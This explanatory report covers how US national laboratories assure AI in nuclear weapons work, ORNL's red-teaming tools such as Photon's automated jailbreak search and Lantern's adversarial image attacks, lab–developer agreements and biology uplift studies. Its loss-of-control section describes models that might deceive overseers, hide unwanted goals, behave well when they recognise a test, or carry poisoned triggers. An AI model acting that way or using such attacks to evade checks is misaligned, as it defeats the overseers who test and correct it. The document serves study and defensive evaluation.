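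The National Academies give an unclassified example. A detonator needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15 volts, a ratio of 3.3.

At a ratio of 1, the uncertainty could use up the whole margin. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because their estimate of U may itself be too low. When the National Academies reviewed the method, the laboratories had not agreed on whether U meant one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) or two, so the same ratio could represent different degrees of confidence.

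### What an AI substitute does to the ratio

A surrogate is an AI model trained on many runs of a simulation to predict its result without running it. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which develops the weapons codes, published its AI strategy as *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben et al., 2023). The document reports surrogates up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation, with "only limited degradation in accuracy". Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the margin.

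Suppose that M is 10 and U is 4, so the ratio is 2.5. Replacing the simulation with a surrogate adds an error of 3 that is independent of the others. Independent errors partly cancel, so engineers can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which raises U to √(4² + 3²) = 5. The ratio falls to 2 because the engineers know less about the weapon, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

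| Error the surrogate adds | Combined U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| None (full simulation) | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 9.2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The errors may not be independent. A surrogate and the simulation could both be least accurate in the same extreme conditions, and err in the same direction. Adding the errors directly, as in the detonator example, gives a U of 7 and a ratio of 1.4.

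A known error of 6 is large, but engineers can plan around it by designing in more margin or going back to the full simulation. If they cannot estimate the error, they cannot calculate the ratio. The true error might be 1, which would hardly matter, or 12, which would lower the ratio to 0.8. Leaving the unknown error out is worse, because it gives a ratio of 2.5, higher than the well-understood surrogate's. A firm upper limit would be enough, since showing that the error stays below 9.2 would show that the ratio stays above 1.

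Surrogates make such limits hard to establish. Ahrens and colleagues note that training can take tens of thousands to millions of examples, while full-scale weapon experiments are few, so simulations have to supply much of the data. A surrogate that copies a code perfectly also copies its mistakes, including any badly tuned parameter. Comparing the surrogate with fresh runs of the code measures the surrogate's added error of 3, but not the code's original error of 4.

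Such a mistake in a surrogate also affects every weapon of a given design, as a misunderstanding about a material would. The National Academies compare that kind of misunderstanding with random failure. If one device in ten fails at random, using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. If instead there is a 10% chance that scientists have misunderstood a material, either all the devices work or all of them fail, so a second one doesn't help.

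The risk of relying on a surrogate depends on its use. Designers can use one to search thousands of options and then run the full simulation on the few they like, in which case a poor surrogate mostly wastes their time. Using a surrogate to look for conditions in which a weapon would fail is riskier, because nobody will think to run the full simulation for a condition the surrogate misses.

### NNSA's own AI programs

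The laboratories were working on trustworthy AI before chatbots became popular. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formed its Vidya project in 2019 to unite several machine-learning efforts for weapons design and stockpile decisions. Its aims included "validated and explainable" methods. Slides from Sandia (Oldfield, 2022) include the same aim in the computing program's wider machine-learning strategy.

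In the 2023 strategy, Ahrens and colleagues added a rule that AI used in decisions with serious consequences should be limited to validated solutions or to work with a "human-in-the-loop" until researchers settle the open questions about trust. The rule is sensible, but it does not define how much validation is enough or what the human must do. A weapons designer who repeats the calculation and a manager who approves a summary both count as a human in the loop, but only the designer is likely to catch a subtle error.

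The strategy also proposed extending foundation models with classified weapons data to help find the causes of defects in stockpiled weapons. The M/U method fits this use poorly because a written diagnosis has no error bar. Engineers could instead test the model on past defects with known causes, keep those causes out of its training data, and count how often its diagnosis is correct.

Most of what NNSA has announced since then is capability work. In June 2026 it opened a cloud with Amazon Web Services for Secret Restricted Data, the first authorized across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, which will host its first Genesis Mission work (NNSA, 2026). In July it presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). An August fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026),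 proposes building frontier-class models on weapons testing data. Its goals also include evaluating AI's reliability, safety and security, but it gives no details.

The pace of these plans makes assurance harder. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said the government can no longer take five to seven years to buy technology and must keep up with industry, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The laboratories will therefore need tests they can repeat quickly for each new model.

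One of the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges calls for tests of AI outputs. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that the challenge proposes language models and agents that would automate safety analyses and independently set up and run large simulation campaigns. The developers would also have to build "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs", which is software that runs each output through a set of checks, and keep logs for auditors.

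Having a language model run a simulation is safer in one respect than asking it for the answer, because an engineer can read the input file the model wrote, correct it and run the code again. But somebody still has to check the inputs, since a simulation can run with a plausible value for the wrong material and produce a result that looks sound but is wrong.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado opened in April 2024 and ran unclassified science for its first year. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced that they would install one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help install it. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox report that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos that May, in locked metal briefcases and with armed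 guards. By August 28, the model was running on the classified network.

OpenAI can change the model behind its public chatbot at any time, but the copy on the laboratory's isolated machine stays the same until somebody carries in new weights by hand. The laboratory can therefore test exactly the model its scientists use. However, known faults also remain until the next delivery.

The publicly listed uses are few and broad. Besides plutonium aging and biological threats, NNSA was applying AI to diagnostic data, experiment design and facility operations, according to its acting head, whom Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted. OpenAI described its nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Neither description mentions designing weapons.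 By September 2026, however, Williams (2026) had written in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the Genesis platform would help improve warhead designs. Either the uses have expanded or the earlier descriptions were incomplete.

OpenAI promised one check, a "careful and selective review of use cases" by its researchers with security clearances, who would also advise on AI safety. This review could keep scientists from using the model for tasks it does badly, but it would not check whether a particular answer is right. The reviewers also work for OpenAI, which benefits when the laboratories use its product more.

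Williams also mentions guardrails configured for national security work. This probably means the model answers some questions the public version would refuse, since weapons scientists would have little use for a model that would not discuss weapons. Guardrails limit what a model will discuss but do not make its answers more accurate.

### Aires Tide as a test of the method

The best public account of how NNSA checks AI-generated designs concerns Aires Tide, the flight test vehicle it announced in June. The vehicle contains no nuclear explosive and measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Engineers gave their specifications to a commercial AI model, which Williams does not name, and received thousands of options. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer narrowed these down, and the engineers refined the design with the model. People then made the final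 choice and checked it against the original requirements.

In May the laboratories dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) called both tests successful but did not publish the criteria. The tests are still valuable evidence because they exposed the vehicle to real air resistance, which errors in simulation code cannot affect. The design had to pass a simulation, a review by engineers and a real flight, so a later check might catch a mistake that an earlier one missed.

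A new warhead design could go through the first two checks, but the nuclear explosive itself could not have its equivalent of a test flight unless the United States resumed explosive testing. Experiments on parts of the weapon would help, and so would old test records, though the records would apply less the further the design departed from those already tested. The most original AI suggestions would therefore be the hardest to validate, even though part of AI's appeal is that it may find designs people would not think of.

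Williams also argues that AI gets around a shortage of engineering talent. But the human check depends on those same scarce engineers, because they are the people who can recognize a bad design. The National Academies found that QMU depends on expert judgment, and several weapons designers told them that the number of experts would shrink without projects and experiments to learn from. If AI takes over the routine design work, fewer young engineers will get that experience. But cheap, fast projects could also let them build more designs and see them fly than their predecessors did, if the laboratories let them do enough of the work themselves.

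### What outsiders could test, and what they have to take on trust

Much assurance research needs no weapons data. A university can train a surrogate on an open simulation code, measure how well it reproduces the code's results, and test whether it flags inputs outside its training data. Researchers can also count how often a language model sets up a simulation incorrectly, or plant errors in its work and see whether engineers notice them.

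NNSA already pays for open work on related problems. It funds a $16 million center, led by the University of Virginia and including the University of Utah, that studies how to predict the behavior of hypersonic vehicles and of materials at temperatures too high to reproduce in a laboratory (University of Utah, 2025). Like weapons designers, these researchers have to make predictions where experiments are scarce. Livermore also has suitable computers for open work. Slides by Bremer list its El Capitan as classified but Tuolumne, which also uses AMD chips, as unclassified.

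Researchers cannot use unclassified test problems to determine how large a surrogate model's errors are for a particular warhead, or how much margin that warhead has to tolerate them. A method that gives accurate error estimates for a heat shield may fail to do so for plutonium under extreme pressure. Cleared staff have to repeat the validation with weapons data, and the results usually stay classified. Even the National Academies put some details of their review in a classified annex.

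Outsiders therefore cannot check how accurate the surrogates are in weapons work, how often o3 has misled a scientist on Venado, or whether OpenAI's reviewers have ever turned down a use. They also cannot tell how strictly the laboratories apply the 2023 rule about keeping a human in the loop.

NNSA states that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but does not give the costs or dates behind the comparison. Without them, outsiders cannot separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which made the whole body in one run. NNSA could probably release those figures, and the number of AI errors its engineers caught, without revealing anything about a warhead.

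## Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research and similar groups

Much of the laboratories' AI security research is unclassified, so outsiders can see more of it than of their weapons work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee set up the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne have since published related tools and papers.

### What the center does, and for whom

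When ORNL announced the center, it said the center would study AI's weaknesses and the risks they create for national security, test AI products, write reports for government and industry, and educate the public. The center began with subjects in which the laboratory already had expertise: cybersecurity, biometrics such as face recognition, intelligence from maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation.

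Edmon Begoli, the center's founding director, has also led national programs on fraud and on preventing suicide among veterans. Amir Sadovnik, who leads the research, was previously an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, according to ORNL's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*. The laboratory employs over 7,000 people, but its public descriptions of the center do not include a headcount or budget.

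The first federal partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate. Both directorates support agencies that are adopting AI tools and need to know whether those tools would withstand an attack.

Vanderbilt University joined ORNL in a partnership on AI assurance in May 2024, according to FORNL (2024), a group of the laboratory's supporters. Its first subject was Air Force autonomous vehicles such as the X-62A VISTA, an experimental jet that had flown the Air Force secretary through simulated threats and combat maneuvers without human intervention. Vanderbilt and ORNL were to supply evidence for the Defense Department's "Continuous Authorization to Operate", under which a system keeps its approval only as long as regular checks support it. This suits AI better than a one-time approval because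 developers keep revising the software.

The partnership also promised to give officials the confidence to adopt AI quickly. ORNL's job advertisement *Managing Director for CAISER* (2026) goes further. The new manager's purpose is to "accelerate the adoption and impact" of AI in national security, and the main duty is to find sponsors and negotiate contracts. Yet ORNL promised "objective scientific analysis" of AI's risks when it launched the center.

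The two aims can coexist. An Air Force officer who wants an autonomous aircraft quickly also wants to know whether an enemy can fool it, and a center that approved bad systems would lose its reputation. Begoli has also called for more regulation of AI testing, according to GovCIO Media's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*. Still, a center that must win its next contract from the offices whose systems it examines has some reason to present a flaw as a problem to fix rather than a reason not to use the system.

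### Four lines of work

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the center's current program starts with assessments of whole systems, including hardware, software, data suppliers and the people involved. Testing only the model in an airport's face recognition gate, for example, might show that it resists every doctored photograph. But the test would miss swapped pictures in the database or an officer who had learned to ignore the alarm, either of which could let the wrong person through.

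A second line of work is testing at very large scale on Frontier, ORNL's exascale supercomputer. A third is research into new attacks and defenses for systems that handle images, language, maps, biometrics, computer networks and vehicles. To test AI that defends networks, the center has a range that simulates large-scale network activity and malware. It works with the laboratory's robotics researchers on drones and ground vehicles.

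The fourth line of research is "TinyML", models small enough to run on a microcontroller, the kind of cheap chip that controls a household appliance. GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI* lists surveillance drones and long-term sensor networks as uses. A remote sensor may have no connection to a larger computer that could catch its mistakes, and an adversary may be able to reach it unobserved, so the model has to be robust by itself.

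The laboratory calls CAISER the nation's premier center of its kind and says that no other center can match its assessments. It offers no comparison to support either claim, though few organizations have a computer like Frontier.

### Photon and what its figures measure

Photon, the center's testing software, automates part of a red team's work. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported its introduction in March 2026. The laboratory built it from DeepHyper, a program that searches for the settings that make a neural network perform best. Photon uses the same kind of search to find the conditions that make a model perform worst.

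According to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, the search begins with attacks from the published literature, develops the ones that succeed and keeps trying others. It ends when the target model's performance stops getting worse. Many searches run at once on different parts of Frontier and share their findings directly, with no central program assigning work, so the processors spend little time waiting.

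ORNL says Photon can run 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts an hour. These prompts are designed to unlock behavior that a model's developer has restricted. ORNL also says Photon kept 1,920 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) more than 95% busy. If both figures describe the same run, each processor handled about one prompt every two minutes. A person working at that pace would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to run as many prompts as Photon does in one hour. The laboratory's estimate that human red teams could take years to achieve similar results is therefore believable if it counts only attempts. But a human tester reads each reply and works out why an attempt failed, so one human attempt may well be as useful as many automatic ones.

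Both figures measure speed. The 95% shows that the chips were not idle, which is an engineering achievement at this scale, but a search can keep every chip busy without finding any weaknesses. ORNL's account does not include the numbers an outsider would need to judge Photon as a safety tool: how many distinct weaknesses it finds, how many of them people confirm, and how many remain after the developer has tried to fix them.

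A large number of prompts may reveal far fewer flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards, which makes 60 successes an hour from 60,000 prompts. Software has to pick them out, because a person reading one reply a minute would need 1,000 hours to read an hour's output. If the software finds all 60 but also mistakes 1% of the failures for successes, it adds about 600 false reports, and only one report in 11 is right. The 60 real successes might all exploit a single flaw that one repair would close, or they might exploit 60 separate flaws.

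Photon stops searching when it can no longer make a model perform worse. At that point it has exhausted its own methods, but an attack unlike any in the literature might still work. The number of jailbreaks also doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because an expert still has to judge whether the answers are correct.

Photon's clearest advantage is that its automated search can repeat the same tests on each new version of a model within hours or days. The laboratory probably needs a copy of the model on Frontier to do this. If the model stayed on its developer's servers, those servers would do most of the computing and Frontier's processors would add little. An open model is easy to copy, but the developer of a commercial model would have to hand over the weights, as OpenAI did for Venado.

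### Three papers

The center's other named tool, Lantern, works at the opposite scale. In *Lantern*, Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) criticize how their own field tests attacks. To publish, researchers usually run an attack on thousands of images and report how often it succeeds. A real adversary may need to alter only one photograph, and can keep adjusting it until the attack works. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still be dangerous if the attacker is patient.

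Lantern lets users try attacks on image models without writing code. The user picks a model and a picture, marks the part of the picture that may change, and runs an attack, then immediately sees the altered picture and the model's new answer. Lantern is built on an open-source library with more than 30 such attacks, and developers can add new models and attacks with a few lines of code.

Young and colleagues give two demonstrations. In the first, they tried to make a model label a minivan as a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They call the attempt a success but then write that the model labeled the altered picture a minivan, presumably a slip for "sports car". In the second, they attacked a face recognition model. The standard settings left obvious noise, but some tuning made the changes much harder to see.

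Two examples show that Lantern works, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed with it or how much faster than with existing software. The article reports no success rates. A fair trial would give the same set of pictures to people with and without Lantern and compare the results. The authors propose linking Lantern to software that quantifies attacks and defenses. ORNL's own research fund paid for the work.

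*The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik, 2025) examines how combining methods of shrinking a model affects its resistance to attack. These methods include storing weights with fewer digits, removing connections that contribute little, and making groups of weights share one value. Engineers often have to combine them to fit a model on a microcontroller. Two changes that are harmless separately could do damage together, so testing each one alone would not be enough.

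Austria and colleagues say the result offers insight into a trade-off between size and security. They see it as groundwork for better adversarial training that preserves the memory savings. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. A large model that withstands a long search on Frontier may be less robust once engineers have shrunk it to run on a drone, so they would have to test the small version again.

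In a third paper, *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to detect jailbreak prompts before a model acts on them. They argue that earlier detectors were either unstable or slow. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a numerical score, and SelfGrader uses these scores directly as a warning signal. It rates how malicious and how benign a prompt appears, which should make the verdict steadier than a single rating would. The co-authors include Olivera Kotevska of Oak Ridge, and the Office of Science supported the work through a program on AI for science. An obvious next experiment would be to test SelfGrader on the prompts that Photon finds most effective, and Oak Ridge has the people and the computer to do it.

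### Related work at other laboratories

| Laboratory | Purpose | Sponsor or home | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (CAISER) | Find weaknesses in AI for national security uses | Air Force and Homeland Security partners; the laboratory's own research fund | Photon, Lantern, conference papers |
| Livermore (Mjölnir) | Let energy companies test AI models under attack | The Energy Department's energy security office | A testbed, opened in April 2026 |
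| Los Alamos | Detect manipulated inputs to models that combine several kinds of data | The laboratory's own research fund and computing program | A paper at a leading machine-learning conference |
| Argonne | Make language models reliable, safe and secure in research | Mathematics and computer science staff | A paper in March 2026 |

Livermore's Mjölnir testbed is the most practical of these projects. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, a utility or supplier can upload a model and run attacks on it to see how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract information from it. Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*, adds that the platform estimates how likely a model is to behave unsafely, expose private data or degrade when part of a system fails. The tests are comparable across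 models, so a buyer can see how much more robust one model is than another.

Such a comparison is more useful than a research paper to a grid operator choosing between two products. But its value is limited by the quality of the attacks used in the test, and a supplier who knew those attacks could prepare a model for them. The testbed also requires a copy of the model to be uploaded, and a utility that rents a chatbot over the internet doesn't have one. The testbed is therefore better suited to models that utilities or their suppliers have built than to large commercial ones.

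Livermore has also studied the trustworthiness of language models more generally. *Evaluating Trust and Safety of Large Language Models*, from the Defense Department information center CSIAC, describes two papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning that had Livermore co-authors.

The Los Alamos method uses topology, the mathematics of shape, to detect patterns that an attack leaves in a model's internal representation of its data. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the team tested it against a broad range of known attacks, on several models and datasets, and that it "consistently and significantly outperformed existing defenses". Attacks designed with knowledge of the method would be a harder and more informative test, because defenses in this field have often failed once attackers learned how they work.

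In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) of Argonne discuss language models that act as "AI scientists". They distinguish reliability (accurate and reproducible results) from safety (preventing accidental physical harm), and treat security as a third goal. The dangers they mention range from biosafety risks to explosions. Argonne's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* says such models may soon help with everything from designing an experiment to drafting the publication. An error early in that process could carry through to the physical experiment. The Genesis Mission plans automated experiments of this kind.

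The Idaho and Pacific Northwest national laboratories have long worked on the security of power grids and industrial control systems. They would be well suited to studying AI in control rooms, because tests there can include the pumps, switches and operators that a supercomputer test leaves out. Sandia has pursued validated and explainable machine learning for weapons codes.

### How much of this concerns loss of control

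AI safety researchers also worry about dangers that can arise without an attacker. A system might pursue a goal its developers did not intend, mislead the people who supervise it, or act in ways they cannot stop. Both Senate bills on AI evaluation by the Energy Department listed deception or loss of control among the risks to study, but none of CAISER's four lines of research is aimed at these dangers.

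A NIST (2026) draft classifies attacks on machine learning by the learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft focuses especially on AI agents, but every category involves an attacker. Nearly all of CAISER's published work fits this scheme. The center's experts told Inside Defense that the most pressing risks were attackers poisoning language models' training data and exploiting existing weaknesses, both of which are classical security problems.

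CAISER's leaders have sometimes described AI security more broadly. In GovCIO Media's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*, Sadovnik spoke of making sure people are "secure from what AI can be doing", and Begoli called AI "a self-acting system". ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* describes a one-day meeting at which CAISER staff spoke to 40 researchers and guests. The morning's technical talks covered face recognition, influencing language models from outside, and files that disguise their type. The afternoon discussion was philosophical and included how society might adjust as machines come closer to cognition. Shaun Gleason, a manager at the laboratory, said at the meeting that threats "emanate from AI systems" as well as affect them.

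The center's and the laboratory's concrete examples of such threats usually involve people misusing AI. Begoli and a colleague used AI to make a video of an invented man with their merged faces and Begoli's voice. It took about two hours and cost $10, and Begoli estimated that proving it false would take months and more than $100,000. ORNL lists misinformation, the extraction of personal data and threats to the power grid, in each case with AI "in the wrong hands". *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, 2025), another Oak Ridge paper, considers AI agents in cyber conflict and cites histories of the Cold War and of China's early nuclear program. This work on misuse and rivalry between states is important, but an AI agent that attacked without being told to would be a different problem.

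Two projects come closer to addressing AI that competently pursues the wrong goal, but both concern systems that make mistakes instead. The Vanderbilt partnership has to show that an aircraft with no human at the controls does what the Air Force requires, and Argonne's definition of safety covers accidents that no attacker caused.

The emphasis on attackers makes sense because attackers already exist, the sponsors have systems to protect now, and researchers can measure whether an attack worked. A poisoned model can behave normally until it receives a particular signal and then do something harmful. A model that had learned to hide an unwanted goal could look much the same from outside, so some methods for finding planted behavior might also help find behavior that arose unintentionally.

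Adapting Photon to search for deception would be difficult. An automated search needs a score to optimize, and it is fairly easy to score whether a model answered a forbidden question. To score deception, the software would have to establish that a statement was false and that the model had information showing it to be false; otherwise it would count honest mistakes as lies. A search that found no deception would be weak evidence that the model was honest, because a model able to deceive its operators might behave well whenever it recognized a test, and thousands of jailbreak prompts in a row are easy to recognize as one.

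## Agreements between the laboratories and AI developers

Testing a commercial model for deception or other faults usually requires the developer's permission and often a copy of the model. The agreement between a laboratory and a developer therefore affects what testers can do and who learns the results. Most of the agreements the Department of Energy has announced are meant to give scientists a useful tool rather than to support this kind of testing.

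### Four legal forms

Partners often start with a memorandum of understanding, which records what they hope to do together. It normally commits neither side to pay for or deliver anything, so a project with a budget needs a further agreement.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a binding contract for joint research. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s to help industry use the federal laboratories' inventions. Both the laboratory and its partner may contribute staff, equipment and computer time. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. A partner company can get an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field.

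In a Strategic Partnership Project, a customer, such as a company or another federal agency, pays the full cost of the laboratory's work. A laboratory can also buy an ordinary commercial subscription or license.

The usual terms are as follows, though negotiators can change many of them.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the results | What the laboratory may publish | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
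| Memorandum of understanding | Each side bears its own costs | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | Not required |
| CRADA | Both contribute, but no laboratory money goes to the partner | Each side owns its own inventions, and the government keeps a license | Results that neither side protects; new data can stay confidential for up to five years | Only if the work plan includes it |
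| Strategic Partnership Project | The customer | Usually the customer, if it is a company using its own money | Whatever the customer has not marked as proprietary | Only if the customer orders it |
| Software purchase | The laboratory or the department | The developer owns the model; the laboratory normally owns what its staff produce with it | Its own research, subject to the license | Only if the buyer arranges it |

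All four forms of agreement allow safety testing without requiring it, but the choice of form affects what outsiders learn. A developer could pay a laboratory to test a model's knowledge of biology, receive a bad result and lawfully keep it private, unless the contract let the laboratory publish the result or report it to other agencies. Under a CRADA, a five-year delay in disclosure would probably last longer than the model would remain in use. If the results contain Restricted Data, the classification rules apply regardless of who paid for the test.

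A laboratory that buys access to a model has no partner to consult, but it can still face limits on testing. Developers' terms of use generally prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, which red teams need to make, and some software licenses restrict the publication of benchmark scores. A laboratory that has bought access for its chemists may therefore need a separate agreement before its red team can start.

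### The memoranda, the consortium and the pledges

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations to support the Genesis Mission. The organizations included the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, and XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions. OpenAI described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and working out later agreements on particular projects.

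Anthropic described a multi-year partnership in energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. It could affect work at all 17 laboratories. All three areas are scientific uses of Claude, but the life sciences work may well raise safety questions, since a model that helps to design a vaccine probably contains a good deal of information about viruses. A later contract would have to provide for an evaluation of that knowledge.

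The Genesis Mission Consortium helps its members turn general intentions into contracts. The department launched it in February 2026, and TechWerx administers it. Its tasks include finding partners, publicizing funding, helping members complete agreements and tracking the results, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Membership grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 by November, Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The consortium's working group on model development and validation would be a natural place to agree on shared tests, but its published duties do not include examining members' models, and a company can join without submitting one.

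FedScoop also reported that industry partners had committed $2.5 billion to the mission in computing, model access, tokens and other support. The report does not break the sum down by company, give the period it covers or explain how the contributions were valued. A developer that values donated access at list price will report more than the access costs it to provide. For example, if a company pledges $10 million of access at list price, scientists use 40% of it, and supplying it costs the company half the list price, the company spends $2 million.

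Donated access could still help safety work, because automated tests like those of Oak Ridge's Photon software use a lot of tokens. But the donor would have to allow such tests, and nobody has said publicly how much of the $2.5 billion, if any, is for them.

### Access is not evaluation

In July 2025 Livermore extended Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, for research in fields including nuclear deterrence and materials science, as Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* describes. Staff may find mistakes that Claude makes in their fields, which helps with assurance if someone collects them. But they are not trying to make it help with a weapon, so even years of trouble-free use would be very weak evidence that it would refuse a determined attacker.

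Access can also require a developer to loosen its safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Anthropic offers national security customers a separate version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

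These changes make sense, since a disease agency needs answers that a member of the public perhaps should not get. But a safety test of the commercial product does not show how a version with fewer safeguards behaves. A laboratory that obtains such a version has to evaluate it separately and do its own monitoring.

### The Los Alamos biology evaluation

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint safety evaluation project. OpenAI had already given 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, a written test on the steps in creating a biological threat. Some used GPT-4 and the internet, and the others used only the internet. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance.

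In the Los Alamos evaluation, experts and novices would perform standard, harmless laboratory procedures with the help of GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's newest model, and try to fix whatever went wrong. The possible tasks included inserting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. These stood in for more dangerous work that requires similar skills.

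Participants could also show the model images or speak to it. Written tests don't measure the value of this, because much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. A novice whose cells keep dying may not know which detail to mention, but a model might detect it in a photograph.

The announcement did not give the number of participants or a date for results, and neither partner appears to have published any. In June 2025 OpenAI mentioned that it had worked with Los Alamos on the role of AI in wet labs, where people handle chemicals and living material, but gave no findings. The partners may have completed the evaluation privately or dropped it.

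The research organization Active Site has since published a similar experiment. In the summer of 2025 it randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models of the time or with the internet alone, on tasks that together modeled how to produce a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but even that difference could have been due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

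In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes to a gene-cloning procedure that made it 79 times as efficient. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, did the bench work. The result shows that a model can help skilled scientists improve a method, but not whether it can make up for a lack of skill. Active Site's trial addressed that question only for models that are now more than a year old. Repeating the Los Alamos design with current models would be worthwhile, particularly if the partners committed in advance to publishing the overall result.

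### The 2026 break with Anthropic

The government's break with Anthropic began as a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. In late 2025 defense officials asked Anthropic to let them use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In a social media post on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

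Accounts differ on when federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and that the Pentagon had six months. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (Taft, 2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes the six months as a phase-out period for existing deployments generally.

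Claude was available throughout Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, canceled an agreement that offered Claude to all three branches of government. Livermore's laboratory-wide rollout began a month before that agreement, so the cancellation would not necessarily have ended the rollout. But the Energy Department also issued its own order to stop using Anthropic's products.

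Besides its instructions on subscriptions, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and it sent "stop-work" orders to Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin barred the agencies from enforcing the president's order or keeping any instruction implementing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation before the president's post, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) lists the Energy Department among the agencies bound by the injunction. The government certified on April 6 that agencies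 had restored access and told contractors to reinstate Anthropic's services, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now* (2026). If the certification was accurate, laboratory scientists lost Claude for 38 days at most.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that the president's order was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. She rejected the agencies' argument that they were merely doing "internal IT housekeeping" and held that the Energy Department's order, among others, was unlawful. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the judgment made the March injunction permanent.

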